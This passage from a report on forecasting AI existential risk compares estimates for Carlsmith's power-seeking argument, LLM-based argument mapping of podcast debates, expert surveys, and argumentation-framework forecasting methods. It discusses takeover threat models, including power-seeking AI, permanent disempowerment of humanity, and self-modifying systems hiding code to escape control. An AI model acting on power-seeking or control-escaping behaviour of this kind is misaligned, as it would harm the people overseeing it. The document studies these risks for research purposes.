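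The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises and much more optimistic on the last three. They gave a 5% chance that damage on the scale of premise 4 would grow into permanent disempowerment, while Carlsmith gave 40%. In the earlier tournament, too, much of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters was about what would happen after AGI. The superforecasters also gave only 40% to premise 6, which Carlsmith considers largely a matter of ethics. Aschenbrenner, who gave it 50%, thought the values of uncorrected AI systems would probably be only slightly wrong and might even be better than human ones, which is a judgment that better forecasting cannot settle.

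Some of the differences may come from how the claims were worded. The reviewers' form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities of claims that it described as imprecise. Thorstad gave premise 3 a 0.1% chance but also wanted a clearer account of what counts as planning. Carlsmith acknowledges that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. He thinks the overall question of whether humanity will permanently lose power is less ambiguous than the steps leading to that outcome.

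### Other routes and timid estimates

Carlsmith's product is the probability of one route to catastrophe. He concedes that it is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because a company might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

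Critics also object that long chains of premises produce low probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. If a forecaster is unwilling to give any premise more than 90%, the conclusion of a six-premise argument can reach at most 53%. Splitting the same argument into 12 premises lowers the limit to 28%.

Forecasters may also fail to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one. The estimate for premise 5 assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, probably after smaller failures that people did not deal with adequately. A forecaster who instead pictures institutions that have handled every problem so far will give too low a number. The gap between Kokotajlo's 95% for this premise and the superforecasters' 5% may partly reflect different ideas of what that world would be like.

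Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* uses a shorter version of the argument with only three premises. Soares gives them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and thinks even this is too low. He also uses a broader definition of APS systems than Carlsmith's, and says this may explain some of the apparent disagreement.

Carlsmith replies that some events do require many things to happen, and that a short argument can hide how many. He gives the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking with the six premises. He also restated each premise as good news and got a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. But that changes only the wording, since all six things must still go wrong for the catastrophe to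 happen.

Soares and Lifland would have preferred to ask what must go right. This change in framing can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four steps an 80% chance. The risk is 41% if the steps are failures that a catastrophe requires, but 59% if they are successes that survival requires. Her reluctance to go above 80% lowers the estimated risk in the first case and raises it in the second.

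Asking for a direct estimate as well is an easy precaution. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The extra 21 percentage points could reflect other routes to catastrophe or a correction to answers he thought were too low, and only he could say which. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, while their median overall estimate was 1%. That gap is harder to interpret because the median for each premise may come from a different person.

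### One diagram for many disputes

A causal diagram can include several routes to catastrophe. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to draw one for the whole debate, made by a group that included David Manheim and Aryeh Englander. The group started from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of some of the main disputed questions, then reviewed the literature, consulted experts, and mapped the main hypotheses and how they relate. The model covers general assumptions about intelligence, the paths to advanced AI, takeoff speed, the risk that training gives a system unintended goals, the effects of safety research, and the ways advanced AI could fail.

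In such a diagram, a forecaster can give her view of takeoff once and see its effect everywhere. As a small invented example, suppose AI could cause a catastrophe by seizing power or by helping terrorists to build a weapon. The chances are 20% and 10% after a fast takeoff, and 4% and 2% otherwise. If the two routes are independent once the speed of takeoff is known, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

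fast takeoff: 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 28%

no fast takeoff: 1 − 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 6%

A forecaster who thinks a fast takeoff is 50% likely gets a total of 17%. If she changes her mind about takeoff, she changes that one number and the probabilities of both routes update. With Carlsmith's list, she would have to work out for herself how to revise premises 4 and 5, and the terrorists would not appear.

The group built a first version of the model in software that accepts probability estimates, which it planned to get from experts. This stage was still mostly a plan when the group presented the model as preliminary in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The diagram could therefore show how the disputes were connected, but not what the experts' views implied when combined or which dispute mattered most.

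Filling in a diagram like this is a lot of work. An event with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with eight causes needs 256. Few experts have a considered opinion on every combination. Carlsmith's reviewers had to give only six probabilities each, and those were enough to show that Lifland and Wallace disagreed mainly about timelines.

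### Extracting arguments from interviews

Drawing the diagram also took a great deal of reading. Koçak and colleagues used language models to do this reading in their analysis of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with people who work on AI. The September 2026 version of their study covers 491 of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

At nearly every stage, a model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic do the task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares their answers and decides. The procedure has five steps:

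1. The models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They extract each conclusion and the premises behind it, label every premise as one of the study's five kinds, and mark whether the guest stated it or left it unsaid.
3. They pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and ask whether one person could hold both. If so, the pair does not count as a disagreement.
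4. In the remaining pairs, they look for divergences, meaning places where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing.
5. They ask whether each divergence would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If it would, it is derivative. If not, it is a root.

The models found 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Of these, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after excluding the 40 in which both came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of these (82%) as incompatible. The share was 37% for pairs about jobs and 26% for pairs about human relationships, so optimists and pessimists contradict each other far more often about existential risk.

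The table gives the average share of each kind of premise among the root divergences on existential risk. If every kind were equally likely to cause a disagreement, the two columns would match.

| Kind | Share of root divergences | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Present or past fact | 19% | 39% |
| Value | 11% | 17% |
| Definition | 4% | 6% |

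Facts account for almost a fifth of the roots of disagreement, about half as many as expected from their share of the premises. The 9,182 pairs all come from the same 193 conclusions, so they provide less evidence than 9,182 independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and found that causal beliefs exceeded their expected share by 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.9. The interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling the conclusions, but not for mistakes the models made in labelling them.

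The models also grouped each side's arguments by the mechanism they rely on. The most common argument among pessimists, made by 12 guests, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten optimists argue that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others say that AI will lack the drives that evolution gave animals, because people design it. Koçak and colleagues describe the dispute as one between design and emergence, over whether AI is a product whose makers can anticipate its behaviour or a process whose abilities and failures exceed human foresight.

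### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun concluded on the podcast that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage those risks. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven divergences between their arguments, including three root divergences.

| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Kind | Status |
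|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | Forecast | Root |
| Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones | An existential failure allows no second chance | Causal | Root |
| Countermeasures have always followed new technologies | An existential failure allows no second chance | Factual | Root |
| Developers can add safeguards step by step | Permanent safety would need hugely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more | Causal | Derivative |
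| Developers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | Verification never reaches certainty, especially for systems that modify themselves | Factual | Derivative |
| Better systems are more controllable and therefore safer | A system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere | Causal | Derivative |
| AI is like the turbojet, which engineers refined over decades | Permanent control is like a perpetual motion machine | Causal | Derivative |

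In the models, all four derivative divergences depend on the forecast in the first row. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about how AI will develop, they should also come to agree about safeguards, verification and the right analogy. Koçak and colleagues add that both men consider extinction unacceptable, so their disagreement is not about values.

The table makes a long, wandering dispute much easier to follow, but several of the models' decisions are doubtful. The two forecasts in the first row can both be true, since AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself. Yampolskiy could also accept that progress will be gradual and still believe that verification never reaches certainty, in which case the fifth row is not derivative. The second and third rows rest on the same premise of his, so the three roots are closer to two. Even the conclusions may be compatible, because a risk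 can be manageable without a permanent guarantee, as with nuclear power stations. If so, the models should have dropped this pair at the third step.

Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check part of the work. The students extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, after improvements to the system, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can extract an argument from a summary. But models also wrote the summaries, and the students did not check which pairs were incompatible or which divergences were roots. The 82% and the table of root divergences therefore depend on steps that only software has checked.

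The software also adds premises that the guests never stated, and the arguments for 76% of the conclusions include at least one. For example, the models added to Yampolskiy's argument that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. He would surely accept that premise, but guests might not accept some of the others. Added premises make up about a third of all causal premises and over 40% of value premises, so some of the divergences may be between premises that neither guest stated.

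All the interviews come from one podcast, whose host likes technical and scientific questions. Economists or officials might disagree about other things. The guests were also mostly not responding to each other. In a direct exchange, LeCun might have granted that safety can never be permanent and asked why it needs to be. But in the long adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters, disagreement also came mainly from different views about causes and forecasts, which makes the broad pattern more believable than any single row of the table.

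### A survey of AI experts

Podcast guests are an unusual group, so a survey of less prominent experts is a useful comparison. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical concepts.

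Field describes one group that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Members of the first group tend to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The second group expects advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thinks researchers should worry about catastrophe. The division resembles the one between design and emergence. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool would probably reject the second or third premise of Carlsmith's argument.

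The groups overlap more than these descriptions suggest, because Field grouped answers that tended to go together rather than sorting people. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements.

Many respondents did not know the main concepts of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, and it underlies Carlsmith's worry about power. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought people could always turn off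 a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the survey cannot show this. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, but worried people may also be more likely to read about it. Working in AI safety could explain both the familiarity and the worry, and most of the safety researchers surveyed came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, and so accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. About 90% of the people Field emailed did not reply, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

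The survey included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. None had a clear effect on opinions. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics merely lack information, but the test was weak. The readings took only five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text.

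The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers are stronger evidence against it. They ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, even though the reviewers had all studied the same long and careful argument.

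## Argumentation frameworks that turn debates into forecasts

Carlsmith's reviewers gave their opinions of his arguments and then their probabilities, but no rule connected the two. A reviewer could find every argument for alarm persuasive and still put the risk at 1%. An argumentation framework supplies such a rule by combining a graph of arguments that attack or support one another with a formula that calculates the strength of the debated claim from a person's opinions of each argument. Anyone can then check whether that person's forecast fits their opinions.

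### How the formula works

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack or support which others, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. An argument's base score is its credibility before anyone considers the arguments that attack or support it.

Most of the work on forecasting uses a formula called DF-QuAD, short for Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate. The calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose strength is simply their base score, and works inwards to the main claim. For an argument with base score b, attackers of strength a₁ to aₙ and supporters of strength s₁ to sₘ:

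A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₘ)

strength = b − b × (A − S), if A is at least as large as S

strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if S is larger

A is zero if the claim has no attackers, and S is zero if it has no supporters. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, two supporters of strength 0.6 and 0.5, and an attacker of strength 0.3. Then S is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, A is 0.3, and the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

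Each extra supporter adds less than the one before, and a single supporter of strength 1 makes all the others irrelevant. The formula also treats every argument as a separate point. If the two supporters above were the same point in different words, S should have been about 0.6 instead of 0.8. A strength of 0.75 measures how well a claim survives the debate and is not a probability of 75%, so a forecasting method needs a further step to turn strengths into probabilities.

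### Proposals, votes and blocked forecasts

In *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022) designed a procedure for turning a group's debates into a forecast. The group starts with an agreed forecast, perhaps based on historical frequencies, and a time limit. It then debates one proposal at a time. Each proposal is a probability, with or without new evidence for it. In their running example, about whether Japan would cancel or postpone the 2020 Olympics, the group starts at 15%. Someone then proposes 75%, citing a poll in which 80% of the Japanese public wanted the games cancelled.

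The others respond with increase arguments, which claim that the proposed probability is too low, and decrease arguments, which claim that it is too high. Ordinary pro and con arguments go below these. Each participant votes on every pro and con argument, from 0 for complete rejection to 1 for complete acceptance, and these votes become the base scores. Participants cannot vote on increase or decrease arguments. Each of these starts with a score of 0.5 that only the arguments beneath it can change, so participants cannot dismiss it without a reason.

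The strengths give each participant a confidence score:

C = average strength of increase arguments − average strength of decrease arguments

If there are no arguments of one kind, that average counts as zero. C lies between −1 and 1. For a proposal p, a participant's own forecast f has to pass three tests:

1. If C is negative, f must be lower than p.
2. If C is positive, f must be higher than p.
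3. The relative change, |f − p| / p, must be no larger than the size of C.

The system blocks a forecast that fails. The participant can then change the forecast, change some votes or add an argument. Everyone has to vote on a new argument, and their votes may invalidate a forecast that had already passed. The debate ends when the graph has stopped changing and every forecast passes.

The tests have some odd effects. If someone adds one increase argument and nobody replies, its strength is 0.5, so C is 0.5 for everyone and they must all forecast above the proposal. A participant who disagrees can bring C down to zero with a con argument, but she cannot forecast below the proposal until someone adds a decrease argument. This forces people to give reasons, but Irwin and colleagues also intended participants to be free to adopt the proposal as their forecast, and the tests allow this only if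 C is exactly zero. They left out an argument type for "the proposal is right" because they feared it would encourage groupthink.

The tests cannot detect insincere votes. A participant determined to forecast 27% can adjust her votes until the system accepts that forecast, and the record will then contain reasons that had nothing to do with it.

### Two forecasters on one graph

In a hypothetical example, the proposal is a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The increase argument is that companies will automate AI research before they know how to control the results. The decrease argument is that smaller accidents will lead governments to restrict AI in time. A concerned forecaster and a sceptic vote on the four arguments beneath these two.

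| Argument | Role | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition leaves companies little time for safety work | Supports the increase argument | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Automated researchers will speed up safety work too | Attacks the increase argument | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Governments tightened the rules after accidents in other industries | Supports the decrease argument | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Takeoff may be too fast for governments to react | Attacks the decrease argument | 0.6 | 0.6 |

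For the concerned forecaster, the increase argument has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75, and the decrease argument has a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.40. Her confidence score is 0.35. Her forecast must be above 20% and no higher than 20% × 1.35 = 27%.

For the sceptic, the increase argument has a strength of 0.45 and the decrease argument 0.65. His confidence score is −0.20, so he has to forecast at least 16% but less than 20%.

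Their confidence scores differ by 0.55. On this graph, changing a vote changes the score by half as much, so the dispute over competition accounts for 0.30 of the difference and the dispute over governments for 0.25. They agree about automated safety work and about how takeoff might outpace governments. To understand each other, they should discuss competition between companies and whether other industries are a good guide.

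Once both forecasts pass, the group's forecast is an average weighted by past accuracy. The measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's forecasts and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A person with Brier score B gets the weight 1 − B. If the concerned forecaster says 27% and has a Brier score of 0.1, and the sceptic says 16% and has a score of 0.3, the group forecast is:

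(0.9 × 27% + 0.7 × 16%) / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 22.2%

A simple average gives 21.5%, so the weights hardly matter here. They will seldom matter much, because someone who answers 50% to every question has a Brier score of 0.25 and keeps three-quarters of the weight of a perfect forecaster. Only someone who was certain and wrong every time gets no weight. Cooke's model, by contrast, can give a badly calibrated expert almost no weight.

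### Which votes would have to change

A critic can use the same graph to contest a result precisely, by choosing the conclusion she wants and calculating which base scores would have to change to reach it.

To persuade the concerned forecaster to go below 20%, the sceptic would have to bring her confidence score down from 0.35 to a negative number. That would happen if her vote on competition fell from 0.8 to less than 0.1. If she instead became certain that automated researchers will speed up safety work, raising that vote from 0.3 to 1, her score would fall only to zero, and she would have to forecast exactly 20%. Changing either of her votes about governments as far as possible would lower the score only to 0.05, so even if the sceptic convinced her completely about the history of regulation, she would still have to forecast more than 20%.

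In a larger graph, the critic can tell whether to raise or lower an argument's base score by counting the attacks on the path from that argument to the main claim. If the number is even, as when the argument attacks one of the claim's attackers, raising its base score can strengthen the claim but never weaken it. If the number is odd, the reverse holds.

Redundant arguments make a conclusion harder to contest. If a claim has two supporters of strength 0.8 and no attackers, S is 0.96, and removing one supporter lowers it only to 0.8. This is reasonable if the supporters are independent reasons, but if they restate the same point, refuting one version has little effect on S because the other remains in the graph.

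The calculation finds the changes that would produce a given conclusion, but it does not show whether those changes are justified. Someone could use it to search for votes that yield the forecast they already wanted. It is most useful when both sides run it, because each learns what the other would have to believe to agree.

### The problem with rare events

The third test measures change relative to the proposal, so a small probability is much easier to lower than to raise. Because C cannot exceed 1, a forecast can be at most double the proposal, but it can fall almost to zero at once.

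This matters for the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, whose median forecasts were 0.12% and 20%. Suppose each debate starts from the last group forecast. A group would need eight debates to rise from 0.12% to 20%, even if everyone had the greatest possible confidence, because seven doublings reach only 15.4%. It could fall from 20% to 0.12% in one debate if everyone's confidence score were −0.994 or lower. With less extreme scores in every debate, the rise would take 18 debates at 0.35 and the fall would take 12 at −0.35.

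The wording of the question also changes the result. If the group asks for the probability of no catastrophe, the move from 0.12% to 20% becomes a fall from 99.88% to 80%. That is a relative change of about 20%, which takes one debate with a confidence score of −0.2, whereas the original wording requires eight debates at full confidence. A test based on odds would avoid this problem, because reversing a question only inverts the odds.

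Whether the limit applies depends on how one reads the paper. In the formal definition, each debate after the first takes the previous group forecast as its proposal. Elsewhere, Irwin and colleagues describe a debate as beginning with a proposed revision, and the Olympics example jumps from 15% to 75%. If people are free to propose anything, a concerned forecaster can propose 20%. But whoever makes the proposal then has a lot of power over which forecasts are allowed. After a proposal of 0.12%, the system would block every forecast above 0.24%, including all those from the concerned group.

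### The 2022 experiment

Irwin and colleagues tested the method by reconstructing four old debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They used 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments from 242 users. Software sorted the comments into debates and inferred about 4,700 votes from them. A vote was 1 if the user had approved of the argument, 0 if they had disapproved, and 0.5 if they had not mentioned it, which was by far the most common case. The proposal in each debate was the average of the forecasts made in that debate's period. When a forecast failed the tests, the software replaced it with the nearest one that passed.

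The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Question | Original forecasts | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.526 |
| Average of the four | 0.217 | 0.214 |

Blocking improved three of the four scores and made the fourth clearly worse. The average gain was little more than 1%. The paper reports a better overall score, 0.204, and an average reduction of 33%, but neither figure matches its results for the individual questions.

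The software classed 82% of the forecasts as irrational, more often for changing the proposal too much than for moving in the wrong direction. This figure probably overstates how often forecasters contradicted themselves, because they had never voted on the arguments, and a vote of 0.5 often meant only that someone had not written a comment. Many such votes tend to leave the confidence score near zero, and the software would then move a forecast towards the proposal, which was the average. This often improves the scores of extreme forecasts, whatever the arguments are. On the first question, the worst individual Brier score fell from 1 to 0.41. The experiment also could not test the accuracy weights, because the users' earlier records were unavailable.

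### From ArguCast to a test of coherence

*ArguCast* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2023) describes a website for this kind of debate and a simpler set of rules. Users can agree or disagree with arguments, then set a probability with a slider. The rules have no proposals and no increase or decrease arguments, because arguments bear directly on the forecast. In the formal version, one argument can also bear on several questions, supporting one answer and attacking another.

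The example question is whether large language models will reach AGI before 2030. One argument in favour is that new abilities have appeared as models have grown. Another user objects that a paper calls these abilities a mirage. An argument against the claim is that scale alone may not be enough. Suppose a user agrees with the argument about new abilities (a base score of 1), disagrees with the one about scale (0), and ignores the objection (0.5). The objection reduces the strength of the first argument to 0.5, and the claim's score rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Her forecast passes if it is above 50%, so 87% passes and 20% does not.

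Another rule applies because she agreed with the argument about new abilities. Nothing supports that argument, and its only reply, which she did not vote on, has a strength of 0.5. The rule therefore requires her to vote on the reply or add a supporting argument.

The fixed threshold of 50% makes no sense for an unlikely event. A forecaster might find most of the arguments about AI catastrophe persuasive and put the risk at an alarming 20%, yet the rule would reject her forecast. In 2023 neither this filter nor the planned method of pooling forecasts was running on the website, and there was no trial of accuracy.

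Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, replaced the fixed threshold with two adjustable ones. If the claim's strength is above the first threshold, usually 0.5, the forecast must be above the second, and if the strength is below the first, the forecast must be below the second. The second threshold can be a starting probability from a betting market or another forecasting site. They also changed how votes are counted, so that an ignored argument has no effect and disagreeing with an attack counts as support.

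If the starting probability is 1%, a forecaster who accepts the case for AI catastrophe can coherently say 20%, and one who rejects it can coherently say 0.12%. But the test checks only whether a forecast is above or below the starting probability, so 2% and 90% would also pass for the first forecaster. People who disagree about AI risk also disagree about the starting probability. If it were 30%, the first forecaster's 20% would fail the test.

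### Three trials of coherence

Gorur and colleagues first tried the coherence test on visitors to a London science festival in June 2024. The 169 participants debated whether England would win that summer's European football championship, whether Labour would win a majority at the coming election, and whether Nvidia would become the world's most profitable company by the end of September. The table compares their average forecasts with those of a betting exchange or, for Nvidia, Metaculus. The number of forecasters is in brackets.

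| Question | Market or Metaculus | All participants | Coherent, threshold 50% | Coherent, threshold from market or Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 20% | 38% (83) | 39% (31) | 35% (27) |
| Labour | 95% | 61% (54) | 61% (25) | 63% (6) |
| Nvidia | 80% | 60% (38) | 65% (20) | 77% (6) |

Using the outside forecast as the threshold moved all three averages towards it. This is weak evidence of better forecasting, because the study compared the averages with the outside forecast rather than with what happened, and used that same forecast to help decide who stayed in the sample. Two of the final averages also come from only six people.

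The second trial used language models and real outcomes. The researchers turned 595 questions from Good Judgment Open into 2,923 claims, one for each possible answer. Four models gave a probability for each claim and separately produced arguments for and against it, with base scores. The researchers then discarded every forecast that did not fit the model's own arguments.

| Model | Accuracy, all forecasts | Coherent forecasts, one argument per side | Coherent forecasts, several arguments per side |
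|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 77% | 80% (55% kept) | 81% (78% kept) |
| Mixtral | 75% | 78% (58% kept) | 75% (57% kept) |
| Llama 3 | 75% | 82% (44% kept) | 79% (71% kept) |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 80% (59% kept) | 73% (66% kept) |

Accuracy was higher among the coherent forecasts in nearly every case. For GPT-4o mini with one argument per side, the figures imply that the discarded forecasts were right only about 53% of the time, so incoherence helped identify unreliable forecasts. But the filter leaves many claims without a forecast, and the claims that remain may be the easy ones. If each question had exactly one correct answer, about 80% of the claims were false, so even 82% accuracy is only slightly better than a forecaster would have achieved by rejecting every claim.

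In the third trial, people judged whether a fictional forecaster called Alex had made a sensible forecast, given Alex's votes on a small graph. The researchers recruited 100 people online, but only 46 passed the attention checks. Their 184 judgements matched the result of the formal test 52% of the time, about what random guessing would produce. The participants accepted 120 of Alex's forecasts, but only 56 passed the test. Agreement was somewhat higher on the more complicated graphs, which the researchers had not expected.

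Gorur and colleagues conclude that people are not naturally coherent and that forecasting systems should filter out incoherent opinions. The result could be explained equally well by the formal test leaving out something people consider relevant. Someone can accept two minor arguments for a claim, reject none, and still think the claim unlikely because of what she knows about the subject. The organisers of a debate about AI risk should at least ask a forecaster what the graph is missing before they exclude her forecast as incoherent.

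### Language models that build the graph

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, use several language models to generate arguments about the same claim. Each model builds its own graph of arguments. Some use only what they learned in training, while others first receive the five most relevant article summaries from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*. A program then merges the graphs, combining two arguments if they have similar meanings and both attack, or both support, the same thing. It gives the merged argument the average or the highest of the original base scores, and DF-QuAD calculates the strength of the claim.

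An invented example shows how merging arguments can change the result. One agent has a supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an objection of 0.2, so its claim, starting from 0.5, has a strength of 0.80. Another agent has a different supporting argument of 0.4 and an objection of 0.7, so its claim, also starting from 0.5, has a strength of 0.35. The combined claim has a strength of about 0.72 if the program treats the two objections as the same and averages them, but 0.56 if it treats them as different. A critic can inspect this decision, which is an advantage over averaging two unexplained numbers. However, the decision depends on a similarity threshold that the researchers chose because it gave the best results in early runs.

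They tested six small or older models on the same 2,923 Good Judgment Open claims and on 388 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. News articles helped on the Metaculus questions, raising the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 from 68% to 81% in one setting. On the Good Judgment Open claims, the articles made little consistent difference, and no single agent did better than 79%, roughly what rejecting every claim would achieve. The agents could use articles from any time before a question closed. Late news makes short-range questions easier, but forecasters predicting takeoff years ahead will have no equivalent.

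Combining agents gave mixed results. In one setting with *New York Times* articles, Gemma scored 66% and Llama 3 scored 44%, while together they scored 75%. In another, on Metaculus questions without articles, they scored 76% and 81% separately but 68% together. Averaging the base scores usually worked better than taking the highest. Groups of three agents often did well but did not always beat their best member. Adding a second layer of arguments often made pairs worse, which Gorur and colleagues attributed to irrelevant arguments.

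Agents seem to help each other most when their arguments are complementary, but this is difficult to arrange. Agents using the two newspapers mostly produced similar arguments, even though their articles came from different sources. Forecasters herd when they reach similar conclusions for similar reasons, and agents that share evidence or training data have many chances to do this.

Merging partly protects against herding, because ten copies of an argument become a single argument with their average base score. It fails when the copies look so different that the program doesn't recognise them as copies. Three unmerged versions of an argument, each with a strength of 0.5, have a combined strength of 0.875, so a group of agents could report a very strong case for fast takeoff that rests on one idea from one widely read essay.

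None of these trials tested forecasts of AI takeoff or AI catastrophe. The AGI question in the 2023 paper is an illustration, and the experiments all used short-range questions about subjects such as politics, sport and business. The evidence for better accuracy on those questions is modest. Concerned and sceptical forecasters could still use a graph like the one above to find the votes on which they differ, since this doesn't require a known outcome, but none of the studies asked them to do so.

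## Finding questions whose answers would change minds

Two forecasters can use an argument graph to find where their votes differ, but it may be decades before anyone can check some of those arguments. If they want evidence to bring them closer, they need a crux that can be answered soon. A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view of the larger question. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They worked in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would move each of them.

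### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the institute chose two groups that would disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had each put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement. Because both groups were selected for their views, the results don't represent experts and forecasters in general.

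The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. The rest of the discussion took place on an online forum.

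Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each. They also developed four questions more carefully, which took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was. The staff then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, since the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the forecaster's original probability of catastrophe.

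The table gives the forecasts of existential catastrophe before and after the project.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring. The discussions therefore account for only part of this small convergence.

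In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. This is evidence against a common explanation of the 2022 results, that the sceptics had never properly heard the case for alarm. But people can summarise an argument without understanding it well, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

The scholars in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* also seldom switched sides, but they had new data to interpret, while the AI forecasters mostly had arguments.

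### What an answer is worth

Value of information measures how much a forecaster expects a question's answer to change their forecast. An answer that would transform the forecaster's view adds little to this value if they are almost sure they won't get it.

Let U be an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and let C be a yes to the crux question. The calculation uses a measure of the distance between two probabilities, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

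KL(a, b) = a × log₁₀(a / b) + (1 − a) × log₁₀((1 − a) / (1 − b))

It is zero if a and b are equal and grows as they move apart. The following formula reproduces the values that Rosenberg and colleagues report:

value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

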